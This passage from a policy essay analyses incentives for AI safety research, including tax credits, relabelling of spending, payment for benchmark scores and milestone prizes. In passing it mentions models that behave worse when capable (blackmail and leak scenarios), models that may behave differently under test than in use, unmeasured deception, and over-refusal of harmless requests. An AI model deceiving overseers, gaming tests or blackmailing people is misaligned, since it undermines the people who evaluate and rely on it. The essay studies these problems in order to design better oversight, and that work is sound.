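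Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a middle course, starting with broad categories and narrowing them later. Narotzki reports that the categories include training staff in secure design and building interpretability tools, and that in their draft the two warn against waiting for perfect measures because delay would favour capability work. But proof that a developer paid an engineer's salary doesn't show what the engineer's work was for, and Narotzki says tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge developers' claims about it. Narrowing the categories later could also be difficult, because developers would by then have a valuable credit to defend.

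### How relabelling works

A developer can profit from a loose definition of safety research without changing any of its work. Suppose a company spends $40 million a year on undisputed safety research and $200 million on training that makes its models both more useful and better behaved. It records the $200 million as product development. Once Congress passes a 25 percent tax credit for safety research, the company's tax department asks engineering managers how much of that training falls under alignment or robustness. The managers have never had to divide it, and they estimate a quarter. The company moves $50 million to an account called safety research, writes a justification for each project and claims the credit. It receives $12.5 million for the reclassified work, which it was already doing.

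The managers may have answered honestly, and a quarter may even be a reasonable estimate. Either way, the government gets nothing for its $12.5 million, even though the company's reported safety spending has more than doubled, from $40 million to $90 million.

Comparing this year's safety spending with last year's does not reveal reclassification, because last year's accounts put the same work under product development and moving it looks like an increase. If the credit pays only for increases, a developer can reclassify another $50 million each year and collect $12.5 million a year for four years before it runs out of mixed-purpose training to reclassify. The government could require developers to recalculate past spending under the new definition, but they would then have a reason to underestimate past safety spending and overestimate current spending.

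### Evidence from other research incentives

Companies in other industries have relabelled spending in this way. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that lowers a company's tax rate on all its profit once its research spending reaches a set share of sales. From 2008, qualifying companies paid 15% instead of 25%. The required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan, profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million would be at 2.5%. By reporting another 1.5 million yuan of research, it could reach 3% and save 3 million yuan in tax.

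Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, began clustering clearly only after that year. In 2011, the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large companies close enough to the threshold to respond.

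Chen and colleagues used companies' accounts to find out how much of this research was real. Chinese companies report research as an administrative expense, together with office salaries, business travel and equipment. If they were calling office costs research, their other administrative expenses should fall suddenly at the threshold. In large companies, those expenses fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Other kinds of cost showed no similar fall, and there was no sign that companies were understating their sales to raise the research share.

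Chen and colleagues used a model of companies' choices to estimate that participating companies had relabelled 24.2% of the research they reported. The share ranged from 4.3% for a company near the bottom to 42.3% for one near the top, and companies with few promising research opportunities relabelled most. The programme also led the median participant to increase its true research spending by 16.4%. Part of the fall in office costs may reflect genuine savings or more accurate bookkeeping. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of it did, relabelling appeared slightly more costly for companies, and their other estimates held.

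The 24.2% is not a forecast for AI developers, because InnoCom gave companies a large reward for crossing a threshold, whereas an ordinary credit pays a little for every dollar. Chen and colleagues calculate that an ordinary credit buys real research more cheaply when relabelling is difficult. A threshold may do better when relabelling is easy, because officials can concentrate on fewer claims. A safety credit for frontier developers would also involve few claims, perhaps a dozen. But the InnoCom companies relabelled even though each had to pass a special audit, and the safety share of a training run is harder for an auditor to identify than a travel bill.

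The British government badly underestimated error and fraud in its research tax relief. HMRC, the UK tax authority, first put the total at £336 million for 2020–21 and later raised it to £1.1 billion, according to MoneyAge's *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*. The higher estimate, 16.7% of the relief, came from audits of randomly chosen claims. About half of all claims broke the rules in some way, according to HMRC comments quoted in a blog post, *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026). The post also cites an example, described by Dan Neidle, of research relief claimed on footballers' wages.

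The rate has since fallen. It was 17.6% in 2021–22 and 9.9% in 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC's 2025–26 accounts estimate 6.4%, or £493 million, for 2023–24, and give an illustrative 5.3% for each of the two years since. HMRC attributes the fall to stricter rules, especially the requirement since 2023 to file online and provide more information about each claim. It also has newer audit data and a new method for large companies, so some of the fall may be due to changes in measurement. The problem is still large enough that the government's auditor qualified HMRC's accounts because of it, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*.

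The British figures are an imperfect measure of relabelling because they include innocent mistakes and outright fraud but leave out relabelling that the rules allow. If the law lets a developer claim for training it would have done anyway, the claim is not an error. A vague definition of safety could therefore produce a very low error rate and still waste most of the money.

The orphan drug credit shows how companies respond to the limits of a narrower definition. In the period Yin studied, it covered 50% of the cost of clinical trials for qualifying diseases. He estimates that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68% on average. This estimate supports Arbel's proposal better than the number of orphan drugs approved does. It also implies that about six in ten of these trials under the Act would have happened without it.

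Yin also found a growing number of trials for "new" rare diseases, which companies had defined by dividing a more common disease into smaller groups of patients. This can be good medicine if a drug works only for some patients. But if better science were the reason, companies should have divided rare diseases as well as common ones, and they seldom divided diseases that already qualified for the credit. They ran many more trials for subdivisions of diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients, where dividing the disease made the trials eligible for a 50% credit. Doctors then prescribed the approved drugs much more often than the size of the official patient group would suggest, so companies were apparently selling to the original, larger market.

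Yin estimates that about 25% of the trials generated by the Act involved this kind of artificial division. At least 10% were trials that companies would have run anyway and relabelled. The rest of the 25% may have been additional research, though not on the diseases Congress wanted to target.

Later evidence is harder to interpret. Kesselheim, in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, notes that orphan designations roughly doubled in about a decade, and that more of them covered parts of common diseases defined by a biological marker, such as a genetic mutation. Many of these divisions are medically real, but The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, argues that the Act rewards some companies for drugs they would probably have produced anyway.

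A developer can divide a training project more easily than a drug company can divide a disease, because the drug company has to provide evidence of how many patients have the disease. The developer could describe part of a general effort to improve reasoning as research on reasoning about safety rules, claim the credit for that part, and use the results in the whole product.

The orphan drug record also suggests which safety work would respond most to a credit. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a lasting increase in trials only for the more common rare diseases. His explanation is that a credit lowers the cost of research but adds nothing to a drug's revenue, so it has less effect where little revenue is available. If AI developers respond the same way, a credit will do most for safety work that almost pays for itself and least for work with no commercial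 use, which has the strongest case for public money.

### Arbel's argument that gaming would be irrational

Arbel accepts that the difficulty of separating safety from capability work is the most serious objection to a safety credit, and he and Eyal-Cohen propose audits to address it. But he doubts that developers would try hard to exploit the credit. They already have ample reason to invest in capability, so he thinks it would be "economically irrational" to design elaborate schemes to redirect a modest safety subsidy, especially when exposure could damage their reputation.

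He is probably right about diversion. A developer that spends billions of dollars on training does not need $12.5 million from a safety credit to buy more chips. But relabelling involves no diversion, because the developer keeps its staff and chips on the same work and changes only the paperwork. If advisers charge $1 million to prepare the claim, the company gains $11.5 million, which is worth the same to its shareholders whether the company is rich or poor. Meta, for example, claimed research credits for its data centres even though it had plenty of money.

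Keeping the subsidy modest does not prevent relabelling, because relabelling is cheaper than research. A developer has to spend another $1 million on safety to earn a $250,000 credit honestly, which leaves it $750,000 worse off unless the research is useful to it. If it relabels instead, it pays only for the paperwork and risks a penalty. A credit large enough to prompt new research will therefore usually prompt relabelling too.

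The size of the reward still affects the amount of relabelling. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. They also estimate that a company can overstate its research slightly at low cost, but that the cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows. AI developers may likewise stretch the definition of safety to cover real projects more often than they invent projects. Such stretching is less brazen than the behaviour Arbel dismisses, and harder to punish.

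The British figures give some support to his point about reputation. In 2023–24, error and fraud was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies but only 3.2% in the other main scheme, which large companies use. Large companies may have more to lose from a scandal, but they can also afford better tax advice. No study appears to have examined whether fear of bad publicity changes how AI developers report safety spending.

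Reputation can deter relabelling only if outsiders find out about it. Tax returns are confidential, and ARI's publication rule would reveal a project's findings but not how much the developer had claimed for it. Relabelling might even improve a developer's reputation, because the company in the earlier example could announce $90 million of safety research, up from the $40 million it used to report.

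Employees are most likely to expose a false impression. The public learned how little computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team had received because people familiar with its work, who knew what the company had promised and what the team had asked for, spoke to reporters. But safety researchers might never see a tax claim, so they could compare it with their own budgets only if the developer had to publish the amount it claimed for each project.

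## Paying for the measurable part of safety

A government that distrusts developers' accounts could pay for something it can check, such as a model's score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. That would make relabelling harder, because a developer cannot raise a test score by changing its bookkeeping. But safety teams also do work that no test measures. If the government pays only for the score, a developer has a reason to move researchers and computing power from that work to improving the score. The resulting loss of unrewarded safety work is called displacement.

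### Teachers, builders and bonuses

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when a reward for one task does more harm than good. One of its examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

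Another example is a homeowner who hires a builder for a fixed price. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between care and speed, so he follows the owner's wishes. Once the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care costs him money, so he puts all his hours into speed. If a careless job is worthless, the owner does best to offer no bonus, even if she can measure the finishing date exactly.

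Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, because employees usually have weaker financial incentives than independent agents. It is not direct evidence of displacement, though, because the research compared how firms organised their sales and did not examine what salespeople neglected.

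The builder is an extreme case because every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. An AI developer can hire more researchers or rent more chips, so paying for measured work would usually displace only part of the unmeasured work.

### A developer with two kinds of safety work

Suppose a developer does an amount *e1* of safety work that the government can measure, such as training a model to pass a refusal test, and an amount *e2* that it cannot, such as studying whether the model would deceive its users. The work costs the developer

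(*e1*² + *e2*²)/2 + *g* × *e1* × *e2*.

The last term describes how the two kinds of work interact. If *g* is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive, because both need the same people and chips. Even without payment, the developer values each unit of either kind of safety work at 1, perhaps because of its reputation or its researchers' convictions. The government pays *b* for each unit of measured work.

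The developer does more of each kind of work until the cost of another unit equals what it gains from it:

*e1* + *g* × *e2* = 1 + *b*

*e2* + *g* × *e1* = 1

Solving these two equations gives

*e1* = (1 + *b* − *g*)/(1 − *g*²)

*e2* = (1 − *g* − *g* × *b*)/(1 − *g*²).

The table uses *g* = 0.5. Its last two columns give the work's total public value, beyond its value to the developer. In the first of these, a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much as a unit of measured work, and in the second they are worth the same.

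| Payment *b* | Measured work *e1* | Unmeasured work *e2* | Public value if unmeasured work is worth 3 and measured work 1 | Public value if both are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A payment of 0.5 doubles the measured work and halves the unmeasured work. An official who looked only at the measured work would call this a success whatever the unmeasured work was worth. But if unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, the public has paid the developer to leave the public worse off.

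The two solutions show why. A payment of *b* raises measured work by *b*/(1 − *g*²) and lowers unmeasured work by *g* times that amount, so every unit of measured work that the government buys displaces *g* units of unmeasured work. If the public values a unit of measured work at *v1* and a unit of unmeasured work at *v2*, it gains *v1* and loses *g* × *v2*. The payment therefore does harm when

*g* × *v2* > *v1*.

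If *g* is 0.5, this happens when unmeasured work is more than twice as valuable as measured work. If *g* is 0.1, meaning the two kinds of work hardly compete, unmeasured work would have to be more than ten times as valuable. Nobody seems to have estimated *g* for an AI developer. It is probably higher in the short run, when the developer has a fixed number of researchers and chips, than over several years.

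The condition applies only while the developer still does some unmeasured work. The developer stops that work at a payment of 1, so larger payments have none left to displace and public value starts to rise again. But if unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, public value returns to 2.67 only at a payment of 1.67, by which point the developer's costs have risen from 0.67 to 3.56.

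A government should also count those costs when it sets the payment. The joint gain to the public and the developer is largest when

*b* = *v1* − *g* × *v2*.

This is a simple case of a general formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom. If both kinds of work are worth 1, the best payment is 0.5. If unmeasured work is worth 3 instead, the best payment is −0.5, so the government should charge the developer for its measured safety work. In practice a developer could avoid such a charge by deliberately doing badly on the test, so the government could do no better than pay nothing. If the developer dislikes risk, measurement error makes the best payment smaller, but it does not turn a harmful payment into a useful one.

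### When paying for measured work is safe

The result reverses when the two kinds of work help each other, which makes *g* negative in the model. For example, a system built to run thousands of safety tests may also make it easier to study rare failures. With *g* at −0.5, a payment of 0.5 raises measured work from 2 to 2.67 and unmeasured work from 2 to 2.33, so the government gets more unmeasured work without paying for it.

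A payment is also harmless if the developer was not already doing any unmeasured work. With *g* at 0.5, a developer whose own motive for unmeasured work is worth 0.5 or less does none of it, even without a payment. Displacement is therefore a danger mainly at developers that already care about problems outside the tests. To estimate how much work a payment might displace, a government would have to find out what each developer's safety researchers were working on before the payments began.

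The government could also avoid displacement by paying for both kinds of work. If the government in the example paid 0.5 per unit of either kind, the developer would do 1 unit of each. Public value would rise from 2.67 to 4 if unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, and from 1.33 to 2 if both are worth the same. But the government cannot observe the amount of unmeasured work, so it would have to rely on the developer's reported spending, which would encourage the developer to relabel other spending as safety work. A reward for test scores is harder to claim falsely than this broad incentive, but it can displace work that matters more.

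Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and the other tasks in another job, with weaker ones. A government could similarly pay developers for test results and give university researchers fixed grants to study deception. Separate teams inside one company would help less, because the same managers would decide how many people and chips each team got. Universities could still lose researchers if developers used the reward money to hire them.

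### When the score stops measuring safety

In the example, measured work has some value to the public. But if a developer can raise its score without making its model safer, *v1* is zero, and the payment does harm as soon as it displaces anything useful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Displacement can happen even with a perfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise their scores.

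How much a government should worry about this depends on how good the available tests are. Developers and researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks meant to measure safety and found that 81% cover only risks that their designers had defined in advance, for example by trying a fixed list of known tricks. Only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated.

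Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count every failure equally. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels. Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests of one kind and 10% of another. If users make the first kind 100 times as often, it results in 20 times as many harmful answers despite its better pass rate. A developer paid for each percentage point of improvement would have no reason to work on the more common problem first.

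### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable, without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was among the benchmarks of the time. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71% of it. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

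The table gives some of their results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
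| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for its answers over other models' | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

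The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was more closely correlated with general ability than two capability tests typically were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A developer can raise its score on such benchmarks just by training a larger model, which makes safetywashing easy. Ren and colleagues list funding as one of the causes of safetywashing, because researchers who want a grant for safety work have a reason to describe capability work as safety. A government reward would give developers the same reason.

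A benchmark whose scores correlate with capability can still measure something the public wants, such as a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions, but rewarding developers for those scores would lead to little additional safety work.

Negative correlations cause a different problem. If the government paid for low scores on knowledge of biological weapons, developers could qualify most easily by having a weak model. To reward safety work, the government would have to compare a model with others of similar ability, or with the same model before that work. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have often tried to establish such rules, and that later work has tended to ignore them. A government could make this comparison a condition of payment, although there may be only a few similar models at the frontier.

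The choice of scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration among chat models. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. Suppose one model always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, while another always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on questions with two possible answers their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.24, where lower is better. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore pay the first model's developer more because that model is more accurate.

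### What newer studies confirm and revise

The models in that study are now old. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly confirm its result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, for which they ran 53 newer and older models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same property. More capable models again tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks. The main patterns were the same for models released before and after October 2024.

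The newer study gives more reason for concern about bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues judged that most of the bias benchmarks they tested were not prone to safetywashing, although part of one, BBQ, was. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score resembled tests of reasoning more than other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that this accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new commercial model.

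They also found that for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two safety benchmarks of the same property was often close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may still be sound, because a word such as "bias" covers several kinds of behaviour. But a law that rewarded developers for "reducing bias" would leave someone else to choose the benchmark, and that choice could determine which developer got the money.

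The format of a test matters too. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that use another AI model to grade written answers tend to agree with one another, even when they are meant to measure different properties. A developer that learned which answers such a grader rates highly might therefore raise its scores for several properties at once without improving any of them.

Rewarding developers for one score can make another worse. In refusal tests, models that refused dangerous requests more often were also more likely to refuse harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. The government can measure both behaviours, so it could pay only developers that do well on both, but this wouldn't work if one of them couldn't be measured.

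Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The usual score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right in 52.7% of its warnings, which gives

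2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If a government rewarded this score, the developer of one of those models could increase its payment by training the model to ignore the records. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records would fix this flaw, because the program would get 50%, no better than guessing.

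Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but in R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. This may be partly because AgentHarm scores a model by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a model too weak to finish the task can look as safe as one that refuses.

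Small samples make such comparisons unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records that models recognised in R-Judge when they compared seven models, but it disappeared (0.02) with 18. A government that rewards only frontier developers would have few models to compare, so it could easily mistake a chance correlation for a real trade-off.

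Targeted safety work can still produce measurable results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone. A government would want to buy this kind of improvement, provided it can separate the effect of the training from that of greater capability.

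### How developers raise their place on a leaderboard

No government yet pays for safety scores, so the best evidence of how developers might respond to such payments comes from public leaderboards, where a high rank brings publicity and customers. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine the models' ranks. Ren and colleagues counted it as an alignment benchmark because it measures whether a model gives people the answers they prefer.

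*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study after noticing that users saw Cohere's model less often than other companies' models. But they also ran experiments on the leaderboard itself.

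In one experiment, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, but random variation of this size is enough for a developer to benefit from repeated attempts. If a model's score varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 attempts will average about 20 points above its true level. A developer that enters 27 different versions can gain more, because it also learns which version the voters like best. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart.

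Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions a leaderboard uses. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, so this method favours large developers.

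Some selection happens outside the leaderboard's rules. In a *Financial Times* interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company and openly criticised Meta's management, but he was also a senior insider describing his own employer's conduct.

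These cases show that developers will put considerable effort into selecting results even when the reward is only publicity and sales. They do not show how far developers would go to raise a safety score, because the rankings were based mostly on general quality. A government could reduce selection by requiring developers to register every attempt in advance and by counting all the results. Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private versions per developer. Such rules would do less to prevent training for the test, which a developer can do on its own computers without making an official attempt. To prevent that, the government would need questions that developers had not seen.

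### Properties with and without an accepted measure

Researchers can measure a model's resistance to known attacks fairly well. Ren and colleagues found that this resistance did not improve automatically with capability. Wang and colleagues found that models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, but with only 19 models the true figure could be much lower. However, a good score gives the government less evidence about attacks invented later than about those in the test.

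Calibration can also be measured with the right formula, and so can a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. A test of dangerous knowledge can show whether a model correctly answers questions about biology or hacking, but it is harder to establish how much those answers would help a criminal.

There is no accepted measure of how well a model avoids deceiving the people who use or supervise it. Researchers often use TruthfulQA in experiments on deception, but it mainly tests what a model knows. A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it takes to be true. An honest model can therefore give a wrong answer because it is mistaken, and a model that answers every question correctly might still lie about something else. To measure honesty, researchers would need a reliable way to find out what the model takes to be true.

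Another approach is to put a model in a situation where it could gain something by behaving badly. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, though they treat this result as exploratory. A government that paid for good behaviour in these scenarios would therefore tend to reward less capable models, whereas one that paid for high TruthfulQA scores would tend to reward the most capable ones. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

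Without a measure, a government cannot calculate the value of work on deception, so it cannot say exactly when *g* × *v2* exceeds *v1*. It may find *g* easier to estimate. Before it pays for resistance to known attacks, it can ask each developer whether raising the score would require the same researchers and chips it now uses to study deception.

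## Prizes, milestones and purchases tied to safety results

A government that trusts a test can pay developers for passing it and let them choose how to pass it. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) of ZEW, a German economic research institute, propose such a scheme for the European Union.

Under their scheme, the EU would announce a milestone that combined a level of safety with a level of general performance. The performance requirement is necessary because a model that produced nothing would be perfectly safe. The first developer whose model reached the milestone would receive a sum fixed in advance. Everyone else could then compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and pay more. Any firm or university could enter.

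Rehse and colleagues hope safety can attract investment as capability did. Developers raised billions because they could show investors that larger models and more data improved performance along a fairly predictable curve. Paid milestones would give developers a reason to look for a similar curve for safety, though nobody knows whether one exists.

### Push and pull compared

Suppose a safety project costs €10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. A government that gives grants (push funding) has to fund five such projects, for €50 million, to get one success on average. If it offers a prize instead (pull funding), the prize must be at least €50 million for a developer to break even on average, so a success costs the public about the same either way.

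Prizes differ from grants mainly in that teams, rather than officials, choose the projects. A team that privately thinks its idea has a one-in-twenty chance of working would still accept a grant, but it would not spend €10 million of its own money for that chance at a €50 million prize. A prize therefore uses knowledge that officials lack. Like payments for test scores, prizes are also hard to obtain by relabelling.

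The drawback is that the money comes late. If the project takes three years, a company that raises money at 10% a year has to earn back €13.3 million on its €10 million. A start-up whose investors expect 25% has to earn back €19.5 million. With a one-in-five chance of success, the company needs a prize of €67 million and the start-up needs €98 million. A €70 million prize would exclude the start-up even if its idea was just as good.

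Rehse and colleagues cite two successful precedents: a commitment to buy a pneumococcal vaccine at a guaranteed price, and the Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In both cases, the sponsor could recognise success, because clinical trials can show whether a vaccine works and a vehicle either finishes the course or doesn't.

### Asking developers how much they need

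The EU would have to decide how large a prize to offer, but developers would exaggerate if it simply asked how much they needed. Rehse and colleagues suggest a survey that makes exaggeration expensive. The EU would first signal that it intended to commit significant funding, and developers would register to compete. It would then ask a random selection of them what the smallest reward is that would make them try to reach the milestone first, and how much they would pay for advanced chips. Each of these developers would then be offered chips at the price named by another that had asked for a similar reward. Ideally, they would have to buy the chips.

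The idea is that developers that need a large reward probably plan to use a lot of computing power, so they also value chips highly. Suppose developers that need €50 million value a batch of chips at €10 million, and developers that need €80 million value the same batch at €14 million. If a developer that needs €50 million claims to need €80 million, it has to pay €14 million for chips worth only €10 million to it.

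Rehse and colleagues say that the opposite holds for a developer that understates its needs. But such a developer would get the chips for less than they are worth to it. If developers that need €30 million value the chips at €7 million, our developer can save €3 million by claiming to need only €30 million. It also has a reason to overstate its needs, because it wants a larger prize, but there is no reason to expect the two motives to balance exactly when it reports its true needs. If the discount on chips matters more, the EU will set the prize too low and attract too few competitors. Rehse and colleagues recommend erring towards a larger prize, which would reduce this risk.

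The link between rewards and chips is also uncertain. A developer that already owns plenty of chips might still need a large reward because it would have to take its best researchers off a profitable product.

Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might collude to push up the prize. They say careful design could reduce the problem but do not explain how. Collusion would be fairly easy in an industry with about a dozen leading companies. If they all agreed to ask for €200 million and to name a low price for chips, they would get both a large prize and cheap chips.

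### Testing by many attackers

Rehse and colleagues would measure safety by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave and others judge whether they succeeded. They argue that a score based on many testers with different approaches is unlikely to be gameable, but they do not test this.

The benefit of using many testers depends on how much their approaches differ. If 20 testers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 0.1%. But if they all use the same published methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and that chance could be close to 70%. Testers who earn a fee for each flaw have a reason to start with methods that have already worked for others.

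A milestone also needs a stable threshold, such as fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding. If the attacks stay the same, developers can train their models to resist them. If testers invent new ones each time, the threshold's difficulty depends on their skill, and a developer could win because it happened to face weak testers. The EU could correct for this by also trying each new set of attacks on an older model. Red teaming by many people is therefore harder to game than a fixed list of questions, but less suitable for deciding who has met a threshold.

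Rehse and colleagues recommend Chatbot Arena for general performance, which they consider difficult to game. They wrote this a few months before Singh and colleagues reported selective testing there. Chatbot Arena also ranks models against one another, so a model can drop below a required rank because a rival has improved.

Their example of a safety measure is factual accuracy when a user explicitly asks for it. This is fairly easy to test. If a model gets 2% of 10,000 questions wrong, the margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points. But customers already pay for accuracy, and more capable models tend to be more accurate, so a developer might reach the milestone without extra safety work.

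Rare catastrophic behaviour is much harder to test. To be 95% confident that a model would cause a disaster in fewer than one in a million conversations, the EU would need about three million test conversations that resembled real use, without a single disaster. The model might also misbehave only when it had an opportunity that no tester had thought of. A milestone scheme would therefore work best for the problems that developers already have the strongest commercial reasons to fix.

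### What a single winner does to competition

Paying only the first developer to reach a milestone favours those already in the lead. Suppose a leading developer has a 55% chance of winning €100 million and three smaller ones have a 15% chance each. If competing costs €16 million, a smaller developer would win only €15 million on average, so it stays out. The leader then has no competitors and can take its time.

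The EU could instead pay €25 million to each of the first four developers that reached the milestone within two years. A smaller developer with a 70% chance of doing so would have an expected payout of €17.5 million, enough to make competing worthwhile. The public would still pay at most €100 million, but the leading developer would have less reason to hurry.

A single prize also discourages sharing. If publishing a useful method lowered the leader's chance of winning from 55% to 45%, publishing would cost it €10 million on average. With four equal payments and four competitors, publishing would not reduce the leader's expected prize money.

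Rehse and colleagues suggest that the programme could require participants to release their models openly, so that others could use the safety techniques. That would help after someone had won, but a leading developer might have to give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train, and anyone who downloaded the model could try to remove its safeguards. Requiring developers to publish only the technique would avoid both problems. Rehse and colleagues also include the option of limiting the programme to EU-based institutions, but this could leave almost nobody to compete, since they note that fewer than a handful of European companies compete internationally in generative AI.

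Arbel suggests using patents to encourage the sharing of safety methods. An inventor would have to license a patented method to everyone on fair terms, and would earn a modest royalty when rivals used it. But royalties might be hard to collect, because rivals would use many of these methods while training models in their own data centres, where the inventor could not see what they were doing.

### Rewarding the buyer

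At Arbel's example rate of 10%, his usage credit would return $100,000 to a business that spent $1 million a year on a certified AI service. The supplier could charge 11% more than an uncertified rival, and the customer would pay no more after the credit. For a developer with $10 billion of eligible sales, the certificate could be worth up to $1.1 billion a year.

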